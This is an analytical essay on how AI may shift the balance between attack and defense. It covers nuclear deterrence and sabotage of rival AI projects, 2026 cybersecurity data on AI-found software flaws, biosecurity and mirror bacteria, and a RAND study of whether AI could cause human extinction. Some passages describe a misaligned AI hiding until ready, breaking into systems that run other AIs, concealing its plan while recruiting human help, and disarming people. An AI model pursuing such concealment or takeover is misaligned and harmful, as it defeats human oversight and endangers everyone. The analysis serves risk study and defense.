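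Deterrence also becomes more complicated as the number of rivals grows. Two nuclear powers have one relationship to keep stable, nine have 36 and 20 have 190. The relationships also affect each other, since a force large enough to survive a joint attack by two enemies may look to either of them like a first-strike force. One commenter on Herd's essay argued instead that more nuclear powers mean more deterrence, because everyone else is a natural ally against an aggressor. This is a good point about an open invasion, but it is less convincing for a nuclear war that would be over before allies could agree on what to do, or for an attack that nobody can trace.

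A country can retaliate only if it knows who attacked it and has a target to strike. Countries can often tell where a missile came from, but they might take weeks to realize that a disease was engineered and never learn who made it. Baliga and colleagues showed that suspicion of one aggressive actor can make it safer for others to attack. Small groups are even harder to deter, because a few people who own a powerful AI and live in several countries have no cities to threaten. Second-strike capability therefore protects best against a small number of states with easily traced weapons, and much less against many AI owners who can choose other weapons.

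### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

Even secure nuclear forces might not deter a rival state from trying to build a superintelligence that would make those forces useless. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a different deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If any state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might secretly corrupt a training run, attack a data center's computers or, as a last resort, bomb the data center. Rivals have reason to do this whether they expect the project to succeed or to get out of control, because either outcome threatens them.

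Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, since data centers are large, fragile and hard to hide. To keep the situation stable, they want governments to make clear in advance which actions would lead to which responses, put data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals see more of what goes on inside the data centers.

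The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because nuclear retaliation punishes an attack that everyone can see has happened, whereas sabotage has to come before the dangerous event, while rivals are still guessing how close it is. A missile launch is a clear threshold, but AI capabilities improve bit by bit, and a training run for a superintelligence might look much like one for a better chatbot. If rivals set the threshold for sabotage low, they will attack harmless projects, but if they set it high, they may act too late.

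The threat may also be too weak to deter. Suppose rivals have a 70 percent chance of noticing a project in time and, if they do, a 70 percent chance of stopping it. The project still has a 51 percent chance of success, which could tempt a state that expected to dominate the world if it succeeded. Even successful sabotage might only delay the project, because the state could rebuild in a better-protected place, perhaps with a stolen or hidden copy of its model.

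Past cases give the idea limited support. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the Stuxnet computer attack damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium. None of the targeted countries had nuclear weapons to respond with. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, but it held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Bombing a data center in a country that already has nuclear weapons would be far riskier, and a government that doubts its rivals would take that risk has less reason to stop.

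*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* largely accepts this reasoning about why states would want to stop a rival's project, but treats it as a reason to expect war. Whether sabotage prevents a war or starts one depends largely on whether the targeted state gives up or retaliates. Its response is uncertain partly for the reasons Fearon gives. Each side has an incentive to exaggerate its determination, and the state that is ahead cannot credibly promise to use its lead with restraint.

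MAIM also works only if data centers are easy to destroy, whereas nuclear deterrence is most stable when each side's missiles are hard to destroy. A government that moved its data centers underground to protect them from terrorists would weaken the threat that was restraining it, and its rivals might attack before the construction was finished.

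## Evidence from cybersecurity

Most claims about how AI will affect attack and defense rely on models and analogies, because nobody has yet fought a war over superintelligence. The main exception is hacking, where attackers and defenders already use AI against each other, and security firms and governments publish counts of the results.

The contest over a software flaw has three stages: finding it, exploiting it and installing a fix. Exploiting a flaw means using it to break into a system or disrupt it. The software's maintainers write the fix, or patch, and then everyone who runs the software has to install it. Attackers can succeed wherever they have a working exploit before the patch is installed.

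AI may help defenders most with finding flaws, since developers can search their own code before they release it. Installing patches is harder to speed up. A hospital, for example, may have to test an update on its own equipment and switch some of it off for the installation. Meanwhile, attackers can learn of the flaw from the published patch, and AI can reduce the time they need to exploit it.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

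Language models found under 20 percent of the software flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the beginning of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. Researchers found most of them with the help of AI, according to the security firm VulnCheck, cited by Loupia (2026) in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*. Microsoft's monthly update fixed a record 206 flaws in June and 622 in July, CyberScoop (2026) reported. In October the company fixed more than 1,400, more than in any earlier full year, according to the news site Krebs on Security.

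A higher count does not mean that software has become more dangerous. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) points out that part of the increase comes from organizations clearing backlogs and people examining open-source projects they used to ignore. The total also includes flaws that developers have found and fixed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has used AI to find and fix hundreds of flaws in a single release cycle.

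But many flaws stay unfixed long after somebody finds them. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos model so they can search important software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports the flaws it finds to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. The table shows the results that Anthropic (2026) published on its disclosure dashboard on November 2.

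| Step | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The table shows backlogs in both review and patching. AI produced almost 38,000 candidates, people had time to review about a sixth of them, and maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. The rows are not strict subsets of one another, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without the outside review.

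Critics give a lower figure. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity, who counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. According to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), the figures differ because 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, while 217 counts only the ledger entries with the status "fixed." Neither includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found in their own products through Glasswing and patched without telling anyone, so both understate what the project has achieved.

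VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to its total between early September and early November, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. VulnCheck has a commercial interest because it sells data about software flaws, but Anthropic agrees that human review is what limits the pace.

False alarms add to the work of maintainers, who have to check every plausible report, while an attacker can ignore the doubtful ones. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. They decided that 19 were not security flaws and that the other six were minor. That accuracy is far below the 94 percent that outside firms found in the cases they reviewed, perhaps because those firms had no chance to filter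 out the bad reports before they reached curl.

Garrity also found that Anthropic had marked 1,654 of the ledger's 7,349 entries as duplicates. He sees this as a sign of delay, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that someone else will find and fix the flaw first. The duplicates also suggest that different searchers tend to find the same flaws, a tendency that Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out. This overlap helps defenders only if they patch the flaws they find, because attackers will probably find any they leave open.

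### Are attackers keeping up?

VulnCheck tracks which flaws attackers are known to have used. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 percent of the number of flaws published in the same period. The figure was 2.7 percent in late 2023. This is a ratio of two separate counts, not the share of new flaws that attackers exploit, because some of the 495 flaws became public months or years earlier. The number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10 percent from the previous half-year, but the ratio fell because the number of published flaws rose by 45 percent.

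Flaws that researchers found with AI do not seem especially useful to attackers. Of 1,061 such flaws, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 percent, about the same as the rate for flaws overall. Garrity concludes that giving defenders access to better models will, for now, probably help them more than it helps attackers, and that companies have exaggerated the danger. He warns that it is too early to be sure, since attackers often begin using a flaw long after it becomes public.

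Attackers seem to be getting faster. In VulnCheck's data, the median time between the publication of a flaw and the first evidence of its use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. An adviser at another security firm, Recorded Future, told Carrier Management (2026) that the average time had fallen from 72 hours to 24. Rapid7 found that 71 percent of exploitation in the third quarter began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). These figures cannot all describe the same set of flaws, since a median of 80 days means that half took longer than that. The firms watch different systems and probably measure from different starting points, so the downward trend is more reliable than any of the numbers.

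By contrast, the share of exploited flaws that attackers were already using by the day of publication fell from 29 percent in 2025 to 23 percent in the first half of 2026. We would expect this if AI helps defenders find flaws first and helps attackers use the ones that are already public. But this is only half a year of data from one firm, and a change in which products attackers prefer could have had the same effect.

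The number of exploited flaws is also a poor measure of the number of victims, because attackers can use a single flaw against thousands of organizations. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day), compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (under seven a day). Many of the October breaches are thought to have involved AI, but the reports don't show how many, or how much harm each breach did.

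The British agency added that the attacks it had seen were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It said good security practices would have prevented nearly all of them. If that is right, defense against these attacks is affordable, but many organizations have not adopted those practices.

Observers disagree about how worried to be. Some people began to speak of "Black October" after a series of critical flaws came to light that month. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert takes reports of exhausted emergency teams as a sign that the system is working, because more people are being brought in to repair the internet. He expects the number of newly discovered flaws to level off, but only after a long time. AI now writes a great deal of new code, which could delay this further.

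### The gap between a patch and its installation

*Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, summarizes an October 2026 test that shows how dangerous this interval can be. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned Mozilla's published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

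A simple example shows why speed matters. Suppose half of the remaining unpatched computers install a patch each week. If attackers need 30 days to prepare an exploit, only 5 percent of computers will still be exposed when they are ready. If AI cuts this to one day, 91 percent will still be exposed. To get back to 5 percent, defenders would have to patch half of the remaining computers about every six hours.

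Many organizations are much slower than that. The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, which organizations should fix first. The telecommunications company Verizon found that organizations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the listed flaws detected on their systems, as Sultan (2026) reports in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*. Organizations had also become slower to fix them. US government guidance now recommends patching the most dangerous ones within three days.

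Rushing to patch flaws has its own risks. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. In one week in November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, and hurried patching may have caused them. A defender can therefore lose the use of its own systems without being attacked. Automatic updates would close the gap sooner, but they would also deliver a bad update to everyone sooner.

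AI might eventually help here too, by testing patches on copies of an organization's systems before anyone installs them. If it does, attackers' current advantage in this interval could be temporary.

### How long is the defenders' head start?

Early access to the best models gives defenders time to prepare. How much time they get depends on how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the leading closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compares the two on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

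*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses different tests and models. It estimates that recent open models lag by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The two studies' estimates are close enough to suggest that defenders have about half a year, and AISI's suggests that this time has been getting shorter.

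Defenders can find many flaws in half a year but apparently can't repair most of them in that time. Project Glasswing had been running for almost seven months when Anthropic published its November figures, and about seven-eighths of the reported flaws were still unpatched. If maintainers made all 629 patches in those seven months, they were fixing about 90 a month. At that rate, clearing the remaining reports would take about four more years, even if no new ones arrived. Some of those reports are false alarms or minor, and maintainers may fix the worst flaws first, so the danger should fall faster than the backlog. But if a head start runs out while most of the work is unfinished, it mainly protects the defenders who acted quickly.

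Some attackers don't have to wait for open models to catch up. The British agency found that they were also using illicitly resold access to AI models. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), the security writer Tom Uren argues that companies can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities in responsible hands by restricting access. He was commenting on a warning that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated, which came from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

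Uren is right that restrictions can't keep these abilities away from attackers for good. Restrictions may still be worthwhile if they delay attackers and defenders use that time to secure their systems. A bank that needs three months to do this gains a lot from a six-month delay but nothing from a two-month one.

### A weakness that defenders found first

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets computers check who they are communicating with, so a serious weakness could affect a vast number of systems at once.

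The companies told the US government before they told the public. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the newer US standards, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in current use. The *Financial Times* reported that the discovery does not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

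This is close to the best case for defenders. As far as is publicly known, the people who found the weaknesses wanted to fix them. They knew whom to warn, and a replacement already existed. If a criminal group or a hostile state had found the weaknesses first, it could have kept them secret and exploited them until someone noticed.

The discovery is less reassuring in another way, because others with similar models may soon find weaknesses too. Two companies found them independently and at about the same time, and others now know that there is something to find. If open-weight models took six or seven months to reach this ability, they would have it in mid-2027, about when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their own switch. Hospitals, local governments and the makers of cheap connected devices will probably take much longer to switch. Open-weight models could also take longer to catch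 up, since the discoveries came from models that were ahead of anything on the market.

A new encryption standard also can't protect messages that were copied before the switch, however quickly everyone makes it. If the old standard has a weakness, people who copied messages years ago may be able to use it to read them.

### Skills and organization

Cryptographers can design a new standard once for the whole world, but each organization has to adopt it separately. Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and international security, argued in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that such differences between organizations make sweeping claims about cyberspace misguided. She defines the offense-defense balance for a particular pair of opponents by comparing the value of an attack to the attacker with the value of defense to the defender, each minus its cost. These costs depend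 mainly on how well each side can create and manage complicated technology.

Slayton argues that attackers have often succeeded because defenders managed their systems badly and attackers usually had simpler goals. Stealing a database is relatively simple, but causing precise physical damage through a computer can be very expensive. Slayton estimated, for example, that Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's uranium enrichment, very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. Judged by cost alone, defense had the advantage, even though the attack damaged its target.

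She also estimated that each side probably valued its goals at about a hundred times what it spent, so the costs are unlikely to have been decisive. This is a problem for any claim that attacks are unlikely because they are expensive. If an attack costs $1 million and success is worth $100 million to the attacker, doubling the cost would do little to deter it. An AI or a government that expected to control the world would have even less reason to care about the cost, as long as it could pay.

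Slayton wrote before AI could do much of the work. If precise attacks are expensive because they take skill, AI that supplies the skill could make them cheap. OpenAI's agents took hours to break into Hugging Face, according to a Bloomberg report that Carrier Management cites, while a human would probably have needed weeks. Still, damaging a particular industrial plant may take knowledge of its equipment that is not on the internet, and perhaps help from someone inside.

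AI can supply defenders with skills as well, but it can't make a company replace old machines or give a volunteer maintainer more free time. Bank of America could hire 1,000 people to install patches, while the maintainer of a small open-source program it relies on may be working alone in the evenings. Both face the same attackers with the same tools, so defenders could have the advantage at the bank even while attackers have it against the program.

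### Why other weapons may be different

Victims of cyberattacks usually recover. A company can restore its files from backups, a bank can reimburse its customers, and engineers can study what went wrong and protect everyone else. Defenders have improved over decades by learning from failures that were damaging but survivable. Those defending against a weapon that kills people on a large scale might not get to learn from even one failure.

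The encouraging figures are also averages. If good practice stops 99 percent of 1,000 attacks, ten succeed. A large economy can easily absorb ten thefts of $10 million each, but if each attack used a weapon that kills a million people, the same rate of protection would leave ten million dead.

Software gives defenders an unusual advantage too, because once a patch is written, copying it to another million computers costs almost nothing. Defenders still struggle to get patches installed, which is a bad sign for any defense that people have to manufacture and deliver.

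Today's attackers may also be a poor guide to future ones. Most criminals want money, so they need their victims to survive and keep paying. The statistics cover only attacks that somebody noticed, and a capable misaligned AI might stay hidden until it was ready to do something much worse than theft.

Hacking could become part of a deadlier attack. A blackout lasting months could kill many people by cutting off water, food and medical care. An attacker might also break into a laboratory, a weapons system or the computers that run other AIs. The evidence from 2026 is mainly about whether attackers can get into such systems, with much less about what they could do once inside.

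## Evidence from pandemics and nuclear weapons

Among known technologies, engineered disease comes closest to letting a small group cause a global catastrophe cheaply, because a pathogen that passes from person to person multiplies at no further cost to the attacker. Hacking is also cheap, and it is common, but no cyberattack has come close to killing millions of people. Nuclear weapons could kill that many, but very few actors can get them. Nobody has yet carried out a catastrophic attack with an engineered disease, so the evidence comes from natural pandemics, laboratory trials and estimates of what attack and defense would cost.

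### Does biology favor attackers?

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that offense may currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI could increase that advantage. They cite one study for this, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the American research institute RAND.

Aveggio's team identified five differences between attackers and defenders, according to a summary in Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025). Four favor attackers. Pathogens spread faster than people can make and distribute vaccines, and an attack costs far less than the defense against it. An attacker can pick any one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or an altered one, while defenders have to prepare for them all. Attackers can fail repeatedly and try again, but a single failure could be disastrous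 for defenders. The fifth difference favors defenders, who have more money, better laboratories and open access to science, while attackers have to work in secret.

The defenders' single advantage could outweigh the attackers' four for as long as it lasts, because a group that can't make a working pathogen gains nothing from how fast one would spread.

### How fast can defenders respond?

If infections double every three days, one case becomes 8 billion after 33 doublings, or 99 days. *Developing pandemic-busting vaccines in 100 days*, by the vaccine funder CEPI, sets a goal of developing a new vaccine in almost exactly that time. CEPI bases the goal on the response to COVID-19. American government researchers designed a vaccine within two days of the virus's genetic sequence being published, and Moderna began human trials after 66 days. But no Western regulator authorized a vaccine for almost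 11 months, and making enough doses took longer.

Real epidemics slow down as people stay home and fewer are left to infect, but they can still spread very fast. The biologist Kevin Esvelt told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States within 100 days of its first sequencing. A deliberate attack could start with more cases. If cases double every three days, an outbreak that begins with 1,000 infections instead of one is about ten doublings ahead, or 30 days.

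Other defenses could be ready sooner. *The Four Pillars*, an essay on protecting people from engineered pathogens, proposes getting respirators to most critical workers within a day and making buildings safe within two weeks. The table compares these targets with CEPI's, assuming infections double every three days until the defense is ready.

| Defense | Target time | Growth in infections meanwhile |
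|---|---|---|
| Respirators from a stockpile | 1 day | 1.3-fold |
| Emergency protection of buildings | 14 days | 25-fold |
| New vaccine | 100 days | Enough to infect everyone |

These times count from when somebody raises the alarm, which could be late. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, distinguishes "Wildfire" pandemics from "Stealth" ones. In a Wildfire pandemic, a lethal disease spreads so fast that essential workers die or refuse to go to work, and society collapses. In a Stealth pandemic, a virus infects most of humanity before anyone becomes seriously ill, as HIV might have done if it had spread through the air.

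Respirators are no help against a disease that nobody knows about, so *The Four Pillars* proposes routinely reading the genetic material in samples to look for unfamiliar pathogens, at an estimated cost of less than $100 million a year. The aim is to find any new pathogen at least a month before most people have caught it. If infections double every three days, this means noticing it by the time about one person in 1,000 has been infected, which is already 8 million people worldwide.

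### Does AI give attackers the skills they lack?

AI could weaken the defenders' main advantage by giving attackers expertise. The largest laboratory trial so far found little sign that AI gave beginners such help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the AI group, 5.2 percent finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group.

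With groups of this size, those percentages amount to four people and five. The trial could have detected a very large effect on completion, but not a modest one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary, reports that the AI group had more success on 16 of 17 measures. If the measures were independent coin tosses, a result at least this favorable to AI would happen about once in 7,000 trials. But the same people did all the tasks, so the measures were not independent, and the result is only weak evidence that AI helped.

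The models used in the trial are now well over a year old. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends repeating such trials about every six months. It also acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether these trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect.

Other tests are more worrying. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, did better than 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Several companies added safeguards to models that year because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. However, a person who knows what went wrong in an experiment may still be unable to carry it out, and some experts think that the need for practical skill and the difficulty of getting equipment and materials remain serious obstacles.

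Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that this need for practical skill creates a false sense of security. They cite, among other examples, a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive. The case shows that a determined extremist can master difficult laboratory work, but an explosive, unlike a pandemic pathogen, doesn't have to be alive or spread from person to person.

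There is less evidence about how much AI helps experts, who may matter more. Suppose AI doubles the success rate of 1,000 untrained would-be attackers from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, and the success rate of ten trained biologists from 20 to 40 percent. On average, the untrained group would have one more success and the biologists would have two more. GovAI wants researchers to start designing trials with experts, which will be much harder to run.

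Specialized biological models may be most useful to people who are already experts. Bengio and colleagues describe one that designed a substantially modified virus, though the virus infects bacteria, not people. They also cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools, which found that only 3 percent had any safeguards.

### Several pandemics at once

In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt (2022) warned that within a decade, tens of thousands of skilled people might be able to find the information needed to start a pandemic, and that releasing many viruses at once could threaten the stability of civilization. The trial doesn't test this forecast, since its participants were beginners.

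Some people conclude that defense will become unaffordable, because an attacker can add another pathogen for much less than it costs to prepare for one. Turner estimates that synthesizing a pathogen costs perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and emergency staff cost billions. Suppose each pathogen costs an attacker $500,000, and preparing a vaccine against it costs defenders $1 billion. An attacker who releases five pathogens spends $2.5 million. If defenders consider 100 pathogens plausible and can't tell which five to expect, they have to spend $100 billion.

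Responding to five outbreaks at once could be more than five times as hard as responding to one, because they would compete for the same hospitals, laboratories and factories. But the difficulty of defense need not grow exponentially with the number of threats, as a stronger version of the argument claims. Ten pathogens can appear in 1,023 different combinations, but ten vaccines are enough for all of them.

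*The Four Pillars* accepts that preparing for one pathogen after another is hopeless against a determined enemy, so it proposes defenses that work against any pathogen. Every pathogen has to enter the body before it can do harm, and air is the hardest route to block because people can't stop breathing. A respirator that removes 99 percent of particles does so no matter which virus they carry. Once such defenses are in place, an attacker's second or third virus adds very little to the cost of protection.

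The essay favors elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber-like masks with replaceable filters. They cost less than $50 each, last for six months of use without a filter change, and can be stored for more than ten years. Studies suggest that the United States would need to protect 12 to 45 million workers to keep power, water and hospitals running. At $50 each, 40 million respirators would cost $2 billion. The essay also gives a lower budget of under $500 million for 30 million respirators, which assumes a price of less than $17 each.

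If two people both wear respirators that let through 1 percent of particles, only about one particle in 10,000 gets from one to the other. This would stop even an extremely contagious virus if people kept the respirators on. But if each infected person would normally infect 20 others, and a tenth of that transmission happens while people eat or sleep without protection, each would still infect about two others and the outbreak would keep growing. People therefore also need clean indoor air, from the filters and lamps in Buterin's plan or, in an emergency, from improvised equipment that researchers have yet to test properly.

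GCSP is more pessimistic about masks and argues that N95s, the common disposable type, would reliably fail in the worst pandemics. The two positions are compatible because *The Four Pillars* rates N95s as about a tenth as protective as elastomeric respirators.

General defenses greatly improve the economics for defenders, but only if somebody buys them before an attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* proposes that the US government require its agencies and the organizations that receive its disaster-preparedness money to have at least one reusable respirator for every critical employee.

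### Mirror life

A hypothetical organism called a mirror bacterium could defeat even some of these general measures. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life uses the same form of DNA and mostly the same form of the building blocks of proteins. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognize it, and so might the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check.

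Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* recounts how 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called in December 2024 for a halt to work on creating mirror bacteria and published a 299-page technical report on the dangers. They warned that the bacteria could escape into the environment and spread uncontrollably, infecting people, animals and plants.

*The Four Pillars* expresses less confidence that its own proposals would work against mirror bacteria, which might survive in soil and dust. If two people wore respirators that each let through one particle in 100, only one in 10,000 would pass from one person to the other. Particles from the ground would pass through only one respirator, so one in 100 would get through. Keeping away from sick people would not be enough either, and buildings would need filtered air for as long as the land outside was contaminated.

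No self-replicating mirror organism existed as of February 2026, according to a World Health Organization statement reported in ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026). Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* cites scientists who think one is more than ten years away and would be very expensive to make. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria don't believe anyone is trying to make them. But according to BBC Science Focus, a United Nations scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make them is growing, since laboratories have already built mirror enzymes and other parts. If AI speeds up the research, making a mirror organism could take less than ten years.

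A UNESCO committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and at least two funders have said they will not pay for such work, ECOticias reports. Scientists are still debating how much of the research leading up to mirror cells to restrict. Individual mirror molecules can't reproduce, and they may make useful drugs because they last longer in the body. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, then regulating the key technologies.

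If somebody made a mirror bacterium, it might be as destructive as the agent in Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom." But it would be much harder to make, and scientists have identified the danger while making one is still difficult.

### Nuclear weapons: strong attack, difficult access

Difficulty of access has protected people from nuclear weapons for 80 years, even though defenders have never found an affordable way to stop a large attack. Military planners describe the problem with a cost-exchange ratio:

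Cost-exchange ratio = cost to the defender of countering an addition to the attacker's force / cost of that addition to the attacker

If the ratio is above one, an attacker with a similar budget can overwhelm the defense by building more weapons. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, argued in 1985 that the United States should deploy a missile defense only if adding to it would be cheaper than adding the weapons needed to overcome it.

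Missile defense has struggled to meet this standard because it has to stop nearly every warhead. Suppose an attacker launches 100 warheads, and each interceptor has an independent 80 percent chance of destroying its target. If the defender fires four interceptors at every warhead, it has an 85 percent chance of stopping them all. With five, the chance is 97 percent. Even if an interceptor costs no more than a warhead, a defender who wants at least a 90 percent chance has to spend $5 for every $1 the attacker spends on warheads. If every warhead travels with four decoys that the defender can't distinguish from it, that rises to $25. The attacker can also save money by putting several warheads on one missile.

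A defender can sometimes bear a bad cost ratio if it is much richer than the attacker. A rich country might pay 25 times as much as a poor one to defend itself against ten warheads, but it could not do so against a similarly wealthy rival with thousands. Governments have the same advantage in biology, where they can outspend a small terrorist group many thousands of times over.

The scarcity of plutonium and highly enriched uranium has limited how many groups could carry out a nuclear attack. Producing either material takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide. Nine countries have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group does. A world where offense is strong can therefore survive for a long time if the weapons are difficult to obtain.

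Scarcity is harder to rely on in biology because pathogens, unlike uranium, reproduce, and anyone can copy a file that contains a genetic sequence. The closest equivalents to scarce uranium are synthetic DNA, laboratory skill and certain kinds of data. Bengio and colleagues describe screening orders for synthetic DNA so that suppliers can refuse dangerous ones. A RAND researcher quoted in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) proposes giving only legitimate scientists access to the data most open to misuse, though restrictions on public data could slow medical research. These barriers can delay misuse, but AI may weaken the one that depends on skill, and nobody can recall data that people have already downloaded.

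### Could AI cause human extinction?

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, led a study of whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. His team began with the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for this to be possible, and then looked for ways to prove it wrong. He describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

| Route | Could it cause extinction? | Main reason |
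|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | The world's 12,000 or so warheads are too few to hit everyone or contaminate all farmland |
| Engineered disease | Plausibly | A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone infected, but isolated groups would have to be reached too |
| Climate change | Not with carbon dioxide, but possibly with much stronger gases | A few hundred megatons of these gases could leave nowhere on Earth fit to live |

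Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it adopted that goal, gained control of the necessary weapons or factories, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and kept running after society collapsed so that it could kill the survivors. The team thinks somebody could create such an AI, perhaps by accident, but that carrying out the plan would be immensely difficult.

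This is much less reassuring about catastrophe than about extinction. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But one that killed only 15 percent, leaving 6.8 billion alive, would meet Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization. A terrorist group that died in its own attack could cause that much death, because it would not need to reach isolated islands or survive without human workers.

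The study also considers only three routes, and a superintelligence might find others. An AI that had already taken control would not need a single weapon that killed everyone. It could disarm people first, then search for survivors over decades.

Defenses against extinction can therefore be quite different from defenses against devastation. A few remote communities with food, clean air and medical supplies might save the species from a pandemic, at a tiny fraction of the cost of protecting everyone. They would not protect the billions of people outside, and they would be much less useful against an AI that was looking for them.
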